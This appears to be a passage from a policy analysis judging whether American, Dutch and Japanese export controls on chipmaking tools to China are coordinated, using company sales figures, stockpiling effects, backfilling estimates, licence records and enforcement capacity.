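Coordination works if a Chinese factory that can't buy a machine from an American company can't buy an equivalent from a Dutch or Japanese one, and if China makes fewer advanced chips as a result. Between 2022 and 2024, American toolmakers' sales to restricted Chinese companies fell by more than half, while those of ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled. Probably only a small part of that increase was business taken from American companies, so these figures are not clear evidence that coordination failed.

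A government could use several measures to check, and all of them can mislead.

| Measure | What it shows | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Toolmakers' sales to China | Whether allied companies gain where American ones lose | Sales rise when buyers stockpile, and totals mix old and advanced machines |
| Customs data | What crossed a border, month by month | The records give the country of shipment, not the toolmaker's nationality |
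| Licence approvals and refusals | How strictly a government applies its rules | Companies rarely apply when they expect a refusal, and sales that need no licence don't appear |
| Advanced chip output in China | How close the controls come to their aim | Estimates vary widely, and output follows machine deliveries by a year or more |
| Diversion through other countries | Whether goods get around the rules | More cases may only mean that officials are looking harder |

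### What the toolmakers told Congress

The best sales figures come from the House Select Committee on the CCP, which published the results of an eleven-month investigation in October 2025. The five largest toolmakers gave it figures for fiscal years 2022 to 2024 and part of 2025. Chinese buyers spent $38 billion with them in 2024, 66 per cent more than in 2022. According to TrendForce, China provided 44 per cent of Tokyo Electron's revenue, 42 per cent of Lam Research's, 41 per cent of KLA's, and 36 per cent each of ASML's and Applied Materials'.

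The committee also asked how much equipment the companies had sold to "restricted" customers, meaning companies on at least one of three American lists and their known affiliates. In 2024 ASML sold $2.98 billion of equipment to customers restricted at the time, Tokyo Electron sold $1.23 billion, and the three American companies together sold $786 million. Only the Commerce Department's Entity List requires export licences. The other two lists limit investment or identify companies with military links, so an American company could also have made some of these sales.

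The figures have other weaknesses. The companies' fiscal years end in different months, and the committee accepted their numbers without checking them. In the committee's main text, American sales to restricted customers fell by 56 per cent, but in a footnote they grew by 16 per cent. The dollar amounts and revenue shares in the main text fit the 56 per cent fall, so the footnote probably mixes up two definitions of a restricted customer.

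Export controls can appear to work or fail depending on which companies are counted as restricted. Lam's sales to companies already on a list fell by about $900 million between 2023 and 2024, but its sales to all the companies that were on a list by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. The committee suspects that newer factories, some of which the United States listed only in December 2024, had taken over from the older ones. Governments should therefore count sales twice, once using the list in force at the time and once applying the latest list to earlier years.

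### Buying ahead of a rule

Chinese factories often stockpile machines when they expect a ban, which distorts sales figures before and after it. In an invented example, factories normally buy 20 machines of a certain type each year. At the start of year 2, a government announces that it will ban sales from year 4, and the factories double their orders until then.

| Year | Bought without a ban | Bought with the ban | Total without a ban | Total with the ban |
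|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| 4 | 20 | 0 | 80 | 100 |
| 5 | 20 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 20 | 0 | 120 | 100 |

The total number of machines delivered, compared with an estimate of what China would otherwise have bought, is a better measure of the ban than annual sales. Annual sales make the ban look like a failure in year 3, when they have doubled, and a complete success in year 4, when they have stopped. But at the end of year 5 the factories own as many machines as they would have owned without the ban, and they got many of them early. The ban doesn't leave China with fewer machines until year 6.

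The committee found that China bought 26 per cent of the immersion lithography machines ASML sold in 2022, 45 per cent in 2023 and 70 per cent in 2024. After the Dutch government restricted the better models, Chinese orders for an older one, the NXT:1980i, nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and ASM told investors that Chinese chipmakers would probably soon buy less because they were struggling to "digest" the equipment they already had. CSIS concludes that many of the machines had probably not yet been installed.

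Some toolmakers gave the committee another explanation. They said customers elsewhere had cut their spending in 2023, which let the toolmakers ship Chinese orders left over from 2021 and 2022. Both explanations may be partly right. Order dates would help separate them, because stockpiling buyers place more orders when a ban looks likely, whereas backlogged orders were placed long before.

### Company accounts for 2025 and 2026

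ASML's later accounts show the expected fall in China's share of sales. China's share of machine sales dropped from 41 per cent in 2024 to 33 per cent in 2025, according to ICTbusiness' *ASML Expects Orders to Surge in 2026*. In January 2026 the company expected China to provide about 20 per cent of total sales that year, TrendForce reported. Total sales include servicing, and China's share of them was 36 per cent in 2024 and 27 per cent in 2025, so the forecast drop is smaller than the machine-sales figures suggest.

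But ASML's sales elsewhere have grown quickly. By October it expected total sales of €44 billion to €45 billion in 2026, about 36 per cent more than in 2025, according to *阿斯麦三季度净销售额116.62亿欧元创新高* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. If China's share does turn out to be 20 per cent, ASML will sell about €8.9 billion there, almost the same as the €8.8 billion it sold in 2025, even though the share will have fallen by about a quarter.

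ASML also can't make enough machines to meet demand from the AI boom, as Euronews' *ASML posts record sales* (2026) reports. With supply this short, China's share depends partly on how ASML divides its output among customers, and ASML could probably sell many of the machines it withheld from China to someone else.

Quarterly figures are too erratic to judge a rule by. China's share of ASML's business jumped from 27 per cent to 42 per cent between the second and third quarters of 2025, according to Taipei Times (2025). ASML's own forecasts are not much more reliable. In July 2025 it expected China's share to be about 25 per cent for the year, but the actual share was 33 per cent, according to Caixin Global's *ASML expects China revenue drop following backlog fueled surge* (2026).

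The share of revenue that the American companies earned from China fell at about the same time. China provided about 34 per cent of Lam's revenue in fiscal 2025 and about 30 per cent of Applied Materials'. Because the fall was similar for companies in both countries, the end of a buying spree explains it better than either government's rules do.

Some of the slowdown in American toolmakers' sales to restricted factories after the American equipment rule of December 2024 may have had another cause, such as factories still having machines in storage. McGuire considers the rule effective because those sales slowed in the three months after it. But ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to restricted customers also ran slightly below their 2024 level in early 2025, even though the rule exempted machines shipped from the Netherlands and Japan.

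### Separating backfilling from market growth

Allied companies would have sold more to China in a growing market even if American companies had faced no restrictions. A rough way to allow for this is to scale up their earlier sales by the growth of the whole market, and subtract the result from what they actually sold:

$$\text{possible backfilling} = S_{\text{after}} - (S_{\text{before}} \times g)$$

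ASML and Tokyo Electron sold $4.21 billion to restricted customers in 2024. The committee reports that these sales had more than tripled since 2022, so they were at most about $1.40 billion then. The American companies' sales to such customers fell by 56 per cent to $786 million, from about $1.79 billion in 2022. The five toolmakers' total sales to China grew by 66 per cent, so $g$ is 1.66.

| Sales to restricted customers ($ billion) | 2022 | 2024 if they had grown with the market | Actual 2024 | Difference |
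|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML and Tokyo Electron | 1.40 | 2.33 | 4.21 | +1.88 |
| The three American companies | 1.79 | 2.97 | 0.79 | −2.18 |

There is good reason to doubt that allied sales to these customers would otherwise have grown exactly as fast as the whole Chinese market. Without that assumption, it does not follow that allied companies captured $1.88 billion of the $2.18 billion that American companies lost.

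ASML made 71 per cent of the allied sales, but these mostly didn't replace American machines, because no American company sells finished lithography machines. They may still have undermined American policy. If the extra sales are divided in proportion to each company's 2024 total, Tokyo Electron's share is about $0.55 billion, or a quarter of the American shortfall. Some of the remaining lost sales probably moved to factories not yet on a list, as in Lam's case, or to Chinese and South Korean toolmakers.

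The lists also grew. The United States added the memory maker YMTC to the Entity List in December 2022, so its purchases could count as restricted in 2024 but not for most of 2022. The figure for allied companies would have risen even if YMTC had kept buying the same machines from the same suppliers.

The amount of possible backfilling also depends on the growth rate used. According to the committee's report, restricted customers' share of ASML's and Tokyo Electron's total revenue from China rose by 50 per cent. McGuire misread this when telling Congress that the total revenue itself had grown by only 50 per cent. If sales to restricted customers more than tripled while their share rose by half, total revenue from China must have more than doubled. Using a $g$ of 2 reduces the possible backfilling from $1.88 billion to $1.40 billion, and Tokyo Electron's part to about $0.41 billion.

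A more reliable estimate would use one fixed list of factories and count each type of machine separately. If Tokyo Electron's sales of etching machines to those factories rose as Lam's fell, but its sales of machines with no American competitor did not rise, backfilling would be the likely explanation.

### What economic studies add

Economists have tried to isolate the effect of controls by comparing affected companies with similar unaffected ones. Matteo Crosignani and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York studied American suppliers of Chinese companies that Washington had put under export controls. The suppliers' shares fell about 2.5 per cent relative to what market movements would predict, reducing their combined market value by some $130 billion.

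According to CSIS's *Collateral Damage*, the affected companies also avoided Chinese customers that the controls didn't target, and they didn't form new relationships with companies in allied countries. CSIS suggests that allied companies may prefer suppliers less likely to burden them with future restrictions. If so, American companies could lose business in allied countries as well as in China. But the study's averages may not apply to the three big American toolmakers, because it covers many kinds of suppliers and those three sold more to China in 2024 than in 2022.

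The European Commission study estimates an average rise of 66 per cent in allied suppliers' equipment exports to China, but its data end in August 2024. The data include much of the stockpiling but none of the later fall, so an update to 2026 might find a much smaller effect.

ITIF models what American chip companies would lose if the controls led to a complete break with the Chinese market, but that projection can't show whether the allies' current rules match. A study of coordination would need to compare American and allied suppliers that sell the same type of machine to the same factories.

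### Customs records, licences and diversion

Customs data appear much sooner than annual accounts, but they have become a less reliable measure of American companies' sales, because by 2024 the three largest shipped most of their equipment for China from outside the United States. A fall in shipments from California may just mean that a company now ships from Singapore.

Diversion through Singapore and Malaysia is hard to spot because both have large equipment factories, so most of what they export to China is probably legitimate production. A sudden rise in machine imports would be more suspicious in a country with few chip factories, especially if similar goods then left for China or Hong Kong. Officials can compare a country's recorded exports with its trading partner's recorded imports, but customs categories are broad and goods such as valves are easy to mislabel.

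Licence records show more directly what a government allows. The House committee obtained two toolmakers' licence applications to supply SMIC and its affiliates. One set covers January 2021 to December 2024, and the other ends in September 2024.

| Applications to the US government | Approved | Denied | Returned without action | Pending | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First toolmaker | 110 | 22 | 32 | 32 | 196 |
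| Second toolmaker | 39 | 5 | 13 | 9 | 66 |

Officials approved 83 per cent of the first company's decided applications and 89 per cent of the second's. Such high rates for a blacklisted company are consistent with the policy set in 2020, which presumed denial only for equipment uniquely required for 10-nanometre or more advanced chips. The committee believes the approved machines were very likely not advanced. Approval rates can also be high under a strict policy if companies stop applying for anything they expect officials to refuse, so the type and number of machines matter more than the approval rate.

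One country's licence records can also leave out most of the trade. In 2023 and 2024 ASML applied for American licences covering its repair subsidiaries in China and two chip factories, SwaySure and SiEn. American officials had approved none of these when the committee looked. But ASML needs no American licence for most of what it ships from the Netherlands, so it may have supplied the same factories from there.

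### Chip output in China

Advanced chip output is the most relevant measure and one of the least certain. For 2025, the American government estimated that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips. Press reports put output at the equivalent of 250,000 of its best model, and one industry analysis put it at 800,000. According to the House committee, the highest estimate depends on a stockpile of memory linked to a possible export control violation. The industry analysis expected output to drop to about 300,000 in 2026 if memory remained scarce. High output in a given year may therefore reflect a past failure of the controls rather than current production capacity.

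Analysts also disagree about how well the controls have worked. IAPS concludes that equipment controls have significantly set back China's production of AI chips, while another CSIS paper describes progress towards the controls' goals as limited. Part of the disagreement is over the baseline, since China's output of advanced chips can be higher than before and still far lower than it would have been with free access to equipment.

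McGuire prefers to measure the technology gap. He told Congress in November 2025 that China had gone from two generations behind the leading chipmakers in 2019 to three. This is reasonable evidence that restrictions have worked, but weaker evidence that coordination has. The Dutch have refused to export EUV machines to China since 2019, which could explain much of the gap even if every later attempt to align the allies' rules had failed.

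### The capacity to enforce and negotiate

CSIS concluded in 2025 that allies' enforcement capacity and willingness to act matter alongside their legal powers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that writes and enforces these controls, has since lost many experienced staff, including people who negotiated earlier agreements. It has also restricted travel to Wassenaar meetings and sharply reduced staff-level contact with foreign governments, according to a 2026 CSIS paper. The paper opposes the MATCH Act, but compelling allies would also require experts to decide which machines belong on the list and whether an ally's rules are equivalent.

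The House committee wants more money and flexible hiring for BIS, and rewards for insiders who report violations. It also suggests offering American expertise to the Dutch and Japanese governments.

There seem to be no useful public figures on how many Dutch or Japanese officials license chipmaking equipment. In the Netherlands, a customs office handles applications on behalf of the foreign ministry, and in Japan the economy ministry decides them. The number of applications may be manageable, since Dutch officials expected their first order to produce only about 20 a year. The shortage is more likely to be of people who can tell whether a spare part is essential or a buyer is a front for a listed factory.

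End-use checks, in which officials visit a buyer to see whether a machine is where it should be, need many more people. As of early 2025, one BIS officer reportedly covered all of South-East Asia and Australasia. In China, American officers cannot visit a site without the commerce ministry's cooperation.

Suppose 5 of 90 machines have moved to a factory their licence doesn't cover, and officers visit 10 machines at random. The chance of finding at least one of the five is

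$$1 - \frac{\binom{85}{10}}{\binom{90}{10}} \approx 45\%$$

With 30 visits, it rises to 88 per cent. Allies could make 30 visits more easily by dividing them and sharing the results. But a visit mainly confirms where a machine is, and an older immersion machine can stay in its approved factory and still print advanced chips after the officers leave.

Toolmakers can notice this more easily because their engineers return regularly. The House committee would require them to inspect factories, sell only to the final user, notify BIS of exports and fit suitable machines with location tracking. Chinese customers would probably object to the inspections, and a company that reported one customer might lose others. Applying the same rule to American, Dutch and Japanese companies would at least prevent a factory from choosing the supplier with the weakest checks.

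The three governments could also repeat the committee's survey every year, with figures broken down by calendar year and type of machine for a fixed list of factories. Tokyo Electron wouldn't want Lam to see its customer list, so officials would have to keep the data confidential and publish only totals. All five companies cooperated with a committee of one country's legislature, which suggests that a joint survey is practical.

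### Signs of failing coordination

Most warning signs can also have a harmless cause, so officials should look for a second sign before blaming an ally. Tokyo Electron, for example, might gain customers because it has a better machine. The causes and remedies below are judgements.

| Sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Allied sales of a machine to listed factories rise as American sales of the same type fall | Different rules on buyers, or different licensing policies | A common list of factories and a shared presumption of denial |
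| Orders jump between an announcement and the date it takes effect | Too much notice, or different starting dates | Private talks, then rules that start everywhere on the same day |
| Sales move from listed factories to new ones with the same owners or neighbours | Lists of named buyers can't keep up | Countrywide controls on the most important machines, and shared ownership records |
| One government approves a sale that another has refused | Officials didn't know of the refusal, or judged the risk differently | Rapid notice of refusals, and consultation before any approval |
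| Machines or parts flow through a country with few chip factories | Diversion by traders | Joint end-use checks and an agreement with that country |
| Advanced chip output grows although few new machines arrive | Stockpiled machines, continued servicing or smuggled parts | Matching controls on servicing and parts |
| National lists stay different for a year or more after a change | Too few technical staff, or an unresolved political dispute | More specialists and regular meetings, or a decision by ministers |
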